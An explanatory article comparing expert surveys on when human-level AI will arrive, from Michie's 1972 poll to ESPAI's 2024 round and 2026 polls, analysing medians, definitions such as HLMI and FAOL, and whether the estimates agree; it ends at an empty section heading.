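# Did expert estimates of when human-level AI will arrive stay the same before and after 2016?

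## What is being compared, and who says the dates are stable?

Surveys of AI timelines ask people who work on artificial intelligence or study it from a related field when they expect machines to match human ability across most or all kinds of work. Such surveys date back to at least 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years remained before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* by the Oxford philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016). By January 2024, *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list maintained by the research group AI Impacts in Berkeley, California, had grown to 20 surveys.

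Organisers of surveys before 2016 mostly handed a questionnaire to people at a conference or wrote to a list of specialists, and often got only a few dozen answers. Since 2016, the main source has been author surveys, which are surveys of people who have published at machine-learning and AI venues. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. ESPAI is much larger than the early surveys, with 352 respondents in the first round (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) and 2,778 in the third (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

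Respondents to the early surveys mostly gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by a year between 2035 and 2050. The ESPAI dates began near 2060, then fell to 2047 and later to 2042. The 2042 date is from the 2024 round, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. Whether the two sets of dates count as similar depends on what each date is based on.

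### What a 50% date is

Hardly anyone claims to know the year human-level AI will arrive, so most questionnaires ask for probabilities. A respondent's 50% date is the year by which they think human-level AI is as likely as not to exist, not a forecast that it will arrive in that year. Someone might give a 10% date of 2030, a 50% date of 2050 and a 90% date of 2150, and so think arrival in either 2035 or 2120 is quite possible.

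Survey researchers usually report the median because the answers are lopsided. Nobody can sensibly name a year before the survey, but there is no limit on how late a year they can name. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick a box for "never". The median 50% date was 2040, while the mean was 2081, with a standard deviation of 153 years.

A made-up group of five shows where the gap comes from. If they answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2133. Change the last answer to 5000 and the mean jumps to 2633, while the median stays at 2040. A "never" has no place in a mean at all, though one can count it in a median as an answer later than all the others. (Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers, seven of them for the 50% date, out of both figures.)

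The phrase "median date" covers two different calculations. For the early surveys it is the answer of the middle respondent. The ESPAI researchers instead build a combined forecast. They take the three pairs of year and probability that each respondent supplies, fit a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to them (the chance that respondent $i$ gives to arrival by year $t$), and average the curves of all $n$ respondents:

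$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The median date is then the year at which $\bar F(t)$ reaches 0.5. Very late answers have limited influence here too, because nobody's probability for 2050 can fall below zero. But the middle respondent's year and the combined forecast's median year can differ, even for the same set of answers.

Neither figure shows how much respondents disagree. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) describes a chart with one line for each expert in a single survey. Half of the experts gave a date before 2061, 90% gave a date within the next hundred years, and a few thought human-level AI would never come.

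### The milestones and the questions

"Human-level AI" is a loose phrase, so survey designers have used narrower terms, most commonly high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom chose HLMI as a new term for their 2012–2013 questionnaire to avoid words like "singularity" that would associate the survey with a particular camp. The ESPAI researchers used the same term in 2016 with a more demanding definition. They also asked about a second milestone, the full automation of labor (FAOL).

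| Term | Meaning | Sample question, in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2012–2013 | A machine can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | By what year is there an even chance of a machine that does most jobs as well as an ordinary person? |
| HLMI, from 2016 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | In how many years is there an even chance that machines could beat human workers at every task, and for less money? |
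| FAOL | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | In how many years is there an even chance that no occupation is left in which people do better or cost less? |
| Fixed-probabilities question | The respondent sees a probability (10%, 50%, 90%) and names the year | By what year do you see a 50% chance of HLMI? |
| Fixed-years question | The respondent sees a number of years ahead (usually 10, 20 and 50) and names the probability | How likely is HLMI within 20 years? |

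Both versions of the HLMI question include the condition that human scientific activity continues without major disruption. The ESPAI wording adds that respondents should think about feasibility, not adoption, so they are estimating when machines could do the work, whether or not any employer has bought them.

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues obtained combined forecasts of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, although the two look like nearly the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. They called the gap surprising and could not fully explain it. Fixed-years questions have also repeatedly produced later dates than fixed-probabilities questions, so the ESPAI researchers put each form to half of their respondents and give the two forms equal weight.

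The two definitions of HLMI are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report with prose drafted largely by language models, describes the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL but uses the 2012–2013 definition of HLMI. The respondents whose answers produced that gap had read the later definition.

### Who says the dates agree

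The claim goes back to January 2015, when Grace (2015) presented AI Impacts' collection of surveys in *A summary of AI surveys*. Her remark covered only the surveys that asked for probabilities. She noted that the date for a 10% chance of human-level AI fell in the 2020s in all of these surveys, the 50% date fell between 2040 and 2050 in almost all, and the 90% date fell between 2070 and 2080 in more than half. Surveys that asked for a year fit this pattern less well, and one from 2005 gave a median of 2085.

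AI Impacts (2015) found that all six surveys that asked for the year by which human-level AI was 50% likely had medians in the 2040–2050 range. That count excludes a set of interviews with a median of 2035, which AI Impacts classed as individual statements. Four of the six were different groups' answers to a single questionnaire by Müller and Bostrom, so there were closer to three separate exercises.

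Grace suspected that this consistency mostly showed that people talk to each other and "hear about similar famous predictions". She also took it as some evidence of accuracy, because wildly different results would have meant that such surveys are inaccurate. In the same post, though, she called these predictions overwhelmingly likely to be inaccurate and biased. She argued only that, with so little else to go on, they would have to be very bad before they were worth ignoring.

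The later form of the claim extends the agreement past 2016, treating the author surveys, with dates from the 2040s to the 2060s, as roughly continuous with the early ones. How convincing that looks depends a good deal on how one groups the numbers. The updated list from AI Impacts combines several meanings of human-level AI, and the 50% dates of twelve surveys range from 2035 to 2074, which is a wide range to call agreement.

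Sarma and colleagues see a different possible continuity. They write that experts have tended to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were asked. The 2047 date from the 2023 survey still falls within that window, and Sarma and colleagues leave open whether real progress in AI has ended the pattern. They also describe the sequence of mid-century, then 2061, then 2047 as a consistent shift towards earlier estimates, although the first change was to a later date.

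### Three meanings of "stable"

Some of this confusion comes from the word "stable", which can describe a group's forecast calendar date, the years remaining (the median date minus the survey year), or the group's underlying belief about how far off some fixed milestone is.

The median date and the number of years remaining cannot both stay the same between surveys taken in different years, because $M = S + R$, where $M$ is the median date, $S$ the survey year and $R$ the years remaining. A median date of 2045 is 33 years away in a 2012 survey but 21 years away in a 2024 survey. For the median to still be 33 years away in 2024, it would have to be 2057.

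Grace was writing about calendar dates. Müller and Bostrom meant years remaining when they said that AI predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when one asks. A stable date and a stable number of years remaining are hard to tell apart in the surveys behind Grace's remark, because they all date from 2009 to 2013 and her range was ten years wide. The difference is easier to see over the longer interval between the 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI, when the combined forecast for HLMI moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060, while the years remaining fell from 45 to 38.

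It is harder to tell whether beliefs changed than whether dates did, because a date depends on both what people think and what they were asked. Suppose a 2012 survey asked only when a machine would handle most professions, and a researcher said 2040. The same researcher would have said 2060 for a machine that beats human workers at every task. If a later survey asks only about that harder milestone and the researcher says 2045, the dates look almost unchanged, even though the researcher now expects the milestone 15 years sooner.

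A steady group figure also does not mean that individuals have kept their views. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), separate samples from 2016 and 2019 gave combined 50% dates of 2058 and 2060, but the combined date for people who answered in both years moved from 2062 to 2076.

A forecaster's date for HLMI can change even if their view of how hard the problem is does not. Suppose that in 2012 a forecaster's own estimates matched Müller and Bostrom's overall medians: a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. If 2022 passes without HLMI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the 10% assigned to the years up to 2022 is ruled out. Half of the remaining 90% is 45%, so the new 50% date is where the original curve reaches 10% + 45% = 55%. On a straight line between the original 50% and 90% dates, that is about 2044, four years later than the original estimate.

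### Agreement and accuracy

Measurements are reliable if repeating them gives the same result, and a forecast is valid if it is right. Forecasts can be reliable without being valid, just as people who set their watches by the same slow clock will agree on the time but all be wrong.

Grace's step from agreement to accuracy is easiest to assess as a matter of odds. Write $A$ for "the surveys are roughly accurate" and $G$ for "the surveys agree". Then

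$$\frac{P(A \mid G)}{P(\text{not } A \mid G)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(G \mid A)}{P(G \mid \text{not } A)}$$

Suppose the odds that the surveys are accurate start at 1 to 4, and that accurate surveys would almost certainly agree. If inaccurate surveys scatter at random and agree only one time in 20, agreement multiplies the odds by 20, to 5 to 1. If inaccurate surveys agree four times in five because their respondents have all heard the same forecasts, agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.25, to about 1 to 3. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a tension between Grace's two thoughts. The more hearsay accounts for the agreement, the less the agreement supports accuracy.

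The people who run these surveys make modest claims for them. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. Grace and colleagues list two signs that their respondents are not accurate forecasters: answers to the same question differ so much that only a few can be near the truth, and small changes in wording change the results a lot. They add that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate in other settings, so the value of the combined forecast is an open question.

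Groups can also err in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He judged that AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had all expected slower progress. These were short-range forecasts, and the same check isn't yet possible for a forecast that human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

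Three explanations could account for any similarity that remains between the early surveys and the author surveys after a fair comparison. Respondents may have looked at the same evidence, such as trends in computing power, and independently reached similar conclusions. They may have started from the same well-known figures, since people's estimates tend to move towards numbers they have already seen or heard, an effect called anchoring. Or the similarity may be a coincidence, with changes in wording, calculation and respondents shifting the dates in opposite directions and cancelling out. More than one of these could be true, since a researcher can study the trends and still have a famous date in mind.

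## What dates did the surveys give before and after 2016?

The record so far runs from Donald Michie's 1972 poll to an online poll in October 2026. Most of it comes from AI Impacts, whose list gives dates for 17 of its 20 surveys. For the four groups that answered the 2012–2013 questionnaire, Müller and Bostrom's own paper is the better source, because AI Impacts' list has the wrong dates for one group. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018. For 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a standing panel of experts, and *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech, 2026), a Romanian news article, covers a poll by the online publication Cybernews.

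Several of the early samples came from conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like ability across many kinds of task.

| Year | Survey | Respondents | Number | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | British and American computer scientists | 67 | – | – | 2022 | – | 50 |
| 2005 | Bainbridge | Contributors to reports on converging technologies | 26 | – | – | 2085 | – | 80 |
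| 2006 | AI@50 | Attendees of a Dartmouth College conference | 123 | – | – | after 2056 | – | over 50 |
| 2007 | Klein | Mostly unknown, probably futurists | 888 | – | – | 2030–2050 | – | 23–43 |
| 2009 | AGI-09 | AGI conference attendees | 21 | – | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 | 31 |
| 2011 | Winter Intelligence | Conference attendees, 44% in related technical work | 35 | 41% | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 | 39 |
| 2011–12 | Kruel | Interviewees, about half in AGI | 37 | – | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 | 23–24 |
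| 2012 | PT-AI | Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 36 |
| 2012 | AGI-12 | Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 28 |
| 2013 | EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 37 |
| 2013 | TOP100 | Most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 37 |
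| 2016 | ESPAI | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | – | 45 |
| 2017 | Walsh | AI experts | 200 | – | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 44 |
| 2017 | Walsh | Robotics experts | 101 | – | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 48 |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Attendees of three AI conferences | 164 | – | 2046 | 2074 | 2117 | 56 |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 296 | 20% | 2039 | 2060 | 2119 | 41 |
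| 2022 | ESPAI | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 | 38 |
| 2023 | ESPAI | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 | 24 |
| 2024 | ESPAI | Authors at six AI venues | 1,580 | 10% | – | 2042 | – | 18 |
| 2026 | LEAP | Expert panel | – | – | – | 2050, if before 2100 | – | 24 |
| 2026 | Cybernews | Authors of AI papers and preprints | 103 | – | – | 2029–2031 | – | 3–5 |

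A dash marks a figure missing from these sources. Respondents in the first four surveys and the Cybernews poll chose a year or a range of years without giving a probability, so the 50% column shows their middle answer.

### The shape of the record

The early range of 2035 to 2050 comes from the seven samples between 2009 and 2013 whose respondents gave probabilities. From 2016 to 2022, every sample of specialists gave 2060 or later, and all but one of those dates were 2065 or earlier. The dates from the next two ESPAI rounds were similar to those from around 2012.

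The expected wait for human-level AI was between 23 and 39 years in the seven early samples, between 41 and 56 years in the samples from 2016 to 2019, and 38 years in 2022. By the end of 2024 it was 18 years, shorter than in any of the early samples, even though the dates had returned to where they were in those samples. The AGI-12 group said 2040 and the authors surveyed in 2024 said 2042, but the first group expected to wait 28 years and the second only 18.

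Two samples can also have almost the same median but differ in their 10% and 90% dates. The philosophy conference group of 2012 gave 2023, 2048 and 2080 for 10%, 50% and 90%. The ESPAI respondents of 2023 gave 2027, 2047 and 2186. Their 50% dates are one year apart, but their 90% dates are 106 years apart. The 10% date was 11 years away for the philosophers and only four years away for the ESPAI respondents. The ESPAI respondents as a group therefore saw a larger chance than the philosophers did of human-level AI within a few years, and also a larger chance of a wait of more than a century.

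In six of the seven early samples, respondents gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by a date between 2065 and 2093. In the seventh, from the Winter Intelligence conference, the date was 2150. No later sample of specialists has a 90% date before 2109. Some of this difference probably comes from averaging everyone's probability curves, as the ESPAI researchers do, because a minority who doubt that human-level AI will ever arrive can keep the average below 90% for a very long time.

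Much like the medians, the 10% dates moved later for a few years and then earlier again. They began in the 2020s, moved into the 2030s and 2040s, and returned to the 2020s in ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds, which gave 2029 and 2027. AI Impacts' summary makes the change look larger because it puts all the dates from surveys after 2016 in the 2030s, except for one of 2046. The summary seems to be out of date, since the table on the same page includes the 2022 and 2023 results.

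### The samples behind the early agreement

All seven early samples were small. Together they contained 263 answers, fewer than the first ESPAI round, and some people answered more than once.

The smallest survey was a paper questionnaire that Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel ran at the 2009 AGI conference. They collected 21 answers, which Müller and Bostrom point out were not anonymous. Respondents estimated when AI would reach several milestones. The median was 2030 for passing the school exams of a nine-year-old, 2040 for the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass for a person) and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. AI Impacts uses the Turing test figure. If it had used the school exam figure, the early range would have started at 2030.

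Sandberg and Bostrom then surveyed people at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011, also on paper but anonymously. Thirty-five people replied (41% of those present). Their median estimate was 2050, ten years later than the median in the 2009 survey. Müller and Bostrom describe this group as a bit more guarded than the AGI-09 group, even though the two overlapped significantly. Because of that overlap, the two surveys aren't fully independent measures of expert opinion.

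Alexander Kruel's interviews in 2011 and 2012 gave a median of 2035, the earliest of the seven. He asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. AI Impacts says such a system might come before fully human-level AI.

The other four samples come from Müller and Bostrom, who emailed a short online questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. Müller had organised the philosophy conference in Thessaloniki in 2011, and he and Bostrom organised one of the two AGI events in Oxford and hosted the other. People at those conferences knew who was writing to them, and Müller and Bostrom think this helps explain the response rates of 49% for the philosophy conference and 65% for the AGI events. Most of the Greek researchers and the highly cited authors probably did not know them, and the response rates were 10% for the Greek researchers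 and 29% for the highly cited authors. The Greek rate is approximate because the request went to a mailing list with about 250 members.

Müller and Bostrom received 170 answers, a response rate of 31%. They sent one questionnaire to anyone who belonged to two groups and counted the reply in both, so the total counts answers by group rather than people. The Greek median comes from 26 answers, so it lies between the 13th and the 14th, and a few different volunteers could easily have moved it by several years.

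People usually quote this survey's overall median of 2040, but three of the four groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. Only the AGI group had a median of 2040, and it supplied 72 of the 170 answers, or 42%. At most half of the people in the other three groups can have answered 2040 or earlier, so the overall median would have been later than 2040 unless several people chose exactly that year. That is plausible, since people like round numbers. Müller and Bostrom summarise the result as a range, 2040 to 2050, which describes their groups better than the single year does.

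### Which dates did the top 100 authors give?

Müller and Bostrom surveyed the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search, and 29 replied. These 29 were the most prominent technical researchers in the early surveys. Their median dates for human-level AI were 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2070 for 90%.

AI Impacts' list gives 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the top 100, but those are the medians for all four groups combined. The sample size and response rate in that row are correct for the top 100, so somebody probably copied the dates from the wrong line. Müller and Bostrom print the group results twice, sorted once by group and once by probability, and the dates for the top 100 are the same both times.

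The ten-year error in one row moves the middle of the seven early medians by eight years. With the correct figure, the medians are 2035, 2040, 2040, 2048, 2050, 2050 and 2050, and the middle one is 2048. The error changes one 2050 to 2040, which makes the middle one 2040. Anyone relying on the list would put the typical early estimate 21 years before ESPAI's 2061, when the gap is 13 years.

AI Impacts' list gives the most-cited authors a median of 2040, the same as the people at the AGI conferences, many of whom were there because they wanted to build human-level AI. The correct median is 2050, the same as that of the Greek researchers, the other mainly technical group. The correction doesn't affect the broader claim that the groups agree, since 2050 is still within the 2040–2050 range that Grace described in 2015.

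### Early surveys that do not fit

Grace's range covered surveys that asked for probabilities. Five earlier or less formal surveys did not ask for them, and only one of those five gives a date similar to Grace's range.

Michie's poll is the oldest. Müller and Bostrom reproduce five figures from his graph under the heading "percentage": 0 for five years, 1 for ten years, 17 for 20 years, 19 for 50 years and 25 for more than 50. These add up to 62, not 100, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 18 of 62 respondents (29%) expected human-level AI within 20 years, 19 (31%) chose 50 years and 25 (40%) expected a longer wait. This reading matches AI Impacts' description of the poll and gives a median answer of 50 years, or 2022. AI Impacts notes that this goes against the common belief that early researchers were wildly optimistic. Michie's respondents expected a longer wait than any of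 the seven samples from 2009 to 2013.

William Bainbridge's 2005 survey gave the latest date in the record, a median of 2085, or 80 years ahead. Its 26 respondents had contributed to reports on "converging technologies", a label for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Most seem to have come from government, national laboratories, universities and companies. Few worked on AI in particular, so one can reasonably give their estimates less weight.

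The same reasoning works less well for AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked 50 years since the workshop where the field got its name. Many prominent AI researchers attended, including every living participant of the 1956 workshop, along with graduate students and a few theoreticians. The organisers polled the audience with multiple-choice questions. They never published the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who printed three of the questions.

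One of these asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, six chose "within 10 years", three chose 11 to 25 years, and 14 chose 26 to 50 years. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". So 100 of the 123, or 81%, did not expect it by 2056. (Adding the two rounded percentages, 41 and 41, gives the slightly higher figure of 82%.)

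AI Impacts' summary counts AI@50 as a median in the 2050s, which is on the early side. When the 123 votes are ordered from earliest to latest, the middle one is number 62. The first 23 are for 50 years or less, so number 62 is the 39th of the 50 votes for "more than 50 years", and over three-quarters of that group expected an earlier date. The exact years these voters expected are unknown, but the median could easily be well past 2056.

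On the same day, 44 of 89 voters (49%) thought that people already understood the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, or would within 50 years. Only 19% expected machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence in the same period. "Never" was also far more common than in Müller and Bostrom's survey six years later, where 4% of answers were that the chance of human-level AI would never reach even 50%. The wording probably accounts for some of the difference, since simulating "every aspect of human intelligence" is a demanding standard.

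Bruce Klein's 2007 survey is the one early survey that fits the dates given after 2016. It drew 888 answers, more than all the other early surveys combined, and its median was between 2030 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom call it informal, and AI Impacts knows little about the participants except that they were acquaintances of someone enthusiastic about AGI. If Bainbridge's survey is rejected because of who answered it, it is hard to accept Klein's as evidence that the dates agree.

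Robin Hanson, an economist, got the most distant answer by asking about past progress. From about 2012, he informally asked around ten AI researchers how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. About half answered between 5% and 10%, and nearly all the rest gave lower figures. At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 years. Only one of the six who commented on acceleration had seen any. The sample is tiny, and when the ESPAI researchers asked similar questions in 2016, they did not seem to find such long timelines, although AI Impacts says that nobody has analysed those answers carefully.

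A bare prediction may not mean the same thing as a 50% date, which is one argument for leaving these surveys out. But accounting for the difference probably wouldn't bring the dates into agreement. Someone who names a single year may be giving the year they find most likely. Forecasts of this kind usually have a long tail of late dates, which puts the most likely year before the 50% date. If Bainbridge's respondents had been asked for a 50% date, they might have named a year even later than 2085.

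The three surveys before 2007 all have median dates 50 or more years away. The surveys from 2007 to 2013, except Hanson's informal poll, have medians that are probably less than 40 years away. The agreement among early surveys therefore covers only about six years of a record that goes back to 1972.

### Later dates from 2016 to 2022

The first ESPAI round surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Their combined forecast was 2061, 11 years later than the latest of the seven early medians.

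Two other teams soon found nearly the same date as the first late result. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed 200 AI experts and 101 robotics experts, who gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061 and 2065 respectively. He also surveyed 548 non-experts, who gave 2026, 2039 and 2060 for 10%, 50% and 90%. The non-experts' dates were closer than the experts' to those specialists gave in 2012.

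*Forecasting AI Progress* gives a date of 2060, from a survey in late 2019 with 296 respondents and a 20% response rate. AI Impacts lists the date as 2059, a negligible difference. This survey is a less independent check on ESPAI than Walsh's because it surveyed authors from the same two conferences. But the forecasts of the newly contacted authors nearly matched those of the 2016 respondents, so the first result did not depend on one set of volunteers.

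The latest 50% date after 2016 comes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who surveyed people in 2018 at ICML, IJCAI (a long-running general AI conference) and a smaller conference on human-level AI. They asked what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly automate. The median respondent thought 21.5% was already possible, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median date for a 50% chance that machines could automate 90% of tasks was 25 years ahead, and for 99% of tasks it was 50 years ahead.

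Counting from 2018, those dates are 2043 for the 90% threshold and 2068 for the 99% threshold. AI Impacts lists 2074, without a definition that would explain the extra six years. With the 99% threshold, the survey gives a later date than any other sample of specialists after 2016, whether the correct figure is 2068 or 2074, but with the 90% threshold its date would fall among those from the early surveys.

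ESPAI's second round, in 2022, gave nearly the same date for human-level AI as the first. The date was first reported as 2059, the figure Portfolio uses, but later papers give it as 2060. The round had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%.

AI Impacts lists 461 respondents for this round and 1,714 for the 2023 round, in each case about 62% of the headline sample sizes of 738 and 2,778. The smaller numbers probably count only those who answered the questions on HLMI. If so, the dates come from fewer people than the headline sample sizes suggest, though still far more than in any early survey that asked for probabilities.

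### Back to the 2040s in 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 the ESPAI researchers surveyed authors who had published at six venues, up from two, and 15% replied. The resulting forecast for human-level AI was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, according to the journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper.

The 50% date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the 10% date moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027. The 90% date moved about a century earlier, from 2288 to 2186, but it had been so remote that the change is weak evidence of when most authors expected human-level AI to arrive.

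The researchers ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio reports that they emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and had 1,580 left after removing people they had invited by mistake. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), a Czech news article from SMARTmania, gives the same fieldwork and publication dates and a response rate of about a tenth.

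The new 50% date was 2042, so the years remaining fell from 45 in 2016 to 18 in 2024. If the forecast had stayed at 2061, the passage of time alone would have reduced the figure to 37. The other 19 years of the drop came from the forecast moving earlier, and nearly all of that change happened after the 2022 round.

The 2042 estimate describes opinion at the end of 2024, when the respondents answered. The results were published 21 months later.

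### The panel and the poll of 2026

Two more recent exercises differ from ESPAI in almost every respect. The first is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters answer new questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It does not say how many experts answered, but 264 experts and superforecasters completed both this wave and the first one, in the summer of 2025.

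The median expert date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. The experts' date seems close to those in the early surveys, or even a little later than the one in ESPAI's latest round, although the panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work.

But these dates carry a condition that the others do not. Panel members first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. They then gave a date on the assumption that this would happen. To turn the second answer into an ordinary forecast, one has to multiply:

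$$P(\text{AGI by year } t) = 0.8 \times P(\text{AGI by year } t \mid \text{AGI before 2100})$$

For 2050 this gives $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of $0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625$. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so linear interpolation gives a date of 2057 or 2058. This conversion is rough, since the median probability and the median date may come from different people. Still, it puts the panel's date closer to those from the 2016 to 2022 surveys than to the 2040s. The panel members were also predicting an unusual event, the point when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system itself arrives.

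Some evidence suggests that the panel expects too little progress in the short run. In the same wave, its members forecast the longest software task that any AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. The benchmark comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, which was most of the expected rise with more than seven months left. This suggests that the experts' date in the 2050s may be too late, but a forecast for one benchmark over eight months is weak evidence for changing it.

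The panel also gave no earlier AGI date that would show whether its view has changed. The question the institute repeated from the first wave was about AI's impact on society by 2040, rated on a ten-level scale. Over nine months, the average answer rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

The Cybernews poll gave a much earlier date. Between October 1 and 9, 2026, 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, including preprints, answered an online questionnaire. According to Playtech, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% said it is impossible. The first two groups total 46.6% and the first three total 66%, so the median answer falls in the three-to-five-year band, or roughly 2029 to 2031.

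No other sample in the record has a median that close, but it is not good evidence that timelines suddenly shortened. The poll defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much easier to meet than beating human workers at every task. More than a fifth of respondents thought existing systems already qualify. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (2026), a French news article on the same poll, treats this as a sign that researchers still disagree about what AGI means.

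The sample is also small, and neither article gives a response rate, so readers can't tell how selective it was. About 44% of respondents were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America. Respondents chose from bands of years rather than giving a probability for each date.

Their other answers suggest less confidence than the dates do. Just over half (52.4%) thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% said it already exists or will arrive within five years, at least 18% of respondents must hold both views. They presumably expect a breakthrough soon, or defined AGI more loosely in one answer than in the other.

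## Were the two generations of respondents asked about the same thing?

Early survey organisers each described human-level AI in their own words. AI Impacts, which collected the wordings, notes that even the abbreviation HLMI stands for "human-level machine intelligence" in some surveys and "high-level machine intelligence" in others. The table lists five of the milestones, roughly from easiest to hardest.

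| Survey | What machines must do | How well | Must they be cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | Pass the Turing test | Well enough to be taken for a person | No |
| Kruel | Science, mathematics, engineering and programming | Roughly as well as humans, "perhaps unevenly" | No |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | No |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, new respondents | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid to do the task | No |
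| ESPAI | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes |

The increase in difficulty is clearest from Müller and Bostrom's milestone to the one from the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* to ESPAI's. The share of work that machines must be able to do rises from "most" to over 90% to all of it, and the required standard of performance rises too. Only ESPAI's definition includes cost, so a robot surgeon that matched human surgeons at ten times the price would count towards Müller and Bostrom's HLMI but not towards ESPAI's.

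In one respect, Müller and Bostrom's milestone is harder to reach than the later ones. They defined HLMI as a machine intelligence that can carry out most professions, which suggests one system with a very wide range of skills. The ESPAI definition refers to "machines", and the 2019 definition to what machines can do "collectively". Thousands of specialised machines, each good at one task, could meet those two definitions without meeting Müller and Bostrom's.

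Müller and Bostrom also came to regret leaving "most" vague, because it could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have. If 20 out of 100 professions employed 70% of all workers, a machine that could do the other 80 would have mastered most professions but only 30% of jobs. One expert wrote back that they didn't know what a "typical human" was, although Müller and Bostrom eventually persuaded them to answer.

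The two easiest milestones are harder to rank. Müller and Bostrom think that a machine meeting their definition would very likely pass a classic Turing test, which would make the test easier than their definition. But Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, who ran the AGI-09 survey, assumed that the test captures all of human intelligent behaviour. Read that way, the test is very demanding, because a judge can ask about anything. AI Impacts points out that people sometimes take it to mean only holding a normal conversation, and that the respondents may not all have used the same definition.

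Kruel's milestone could come before or after Müller and Bostrom's. A machine could match human scientists and programmers without being able to cook or nurse. It could also carry out most professions but do science poorly, because scientists make up a small part of the workforce. The milestone in the 2011 Winter Intelligence survey can't be ranked against either, because its organisers asked about "human-level machine intelligence" without defining the term in the question.

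### The same date for a harder milestone

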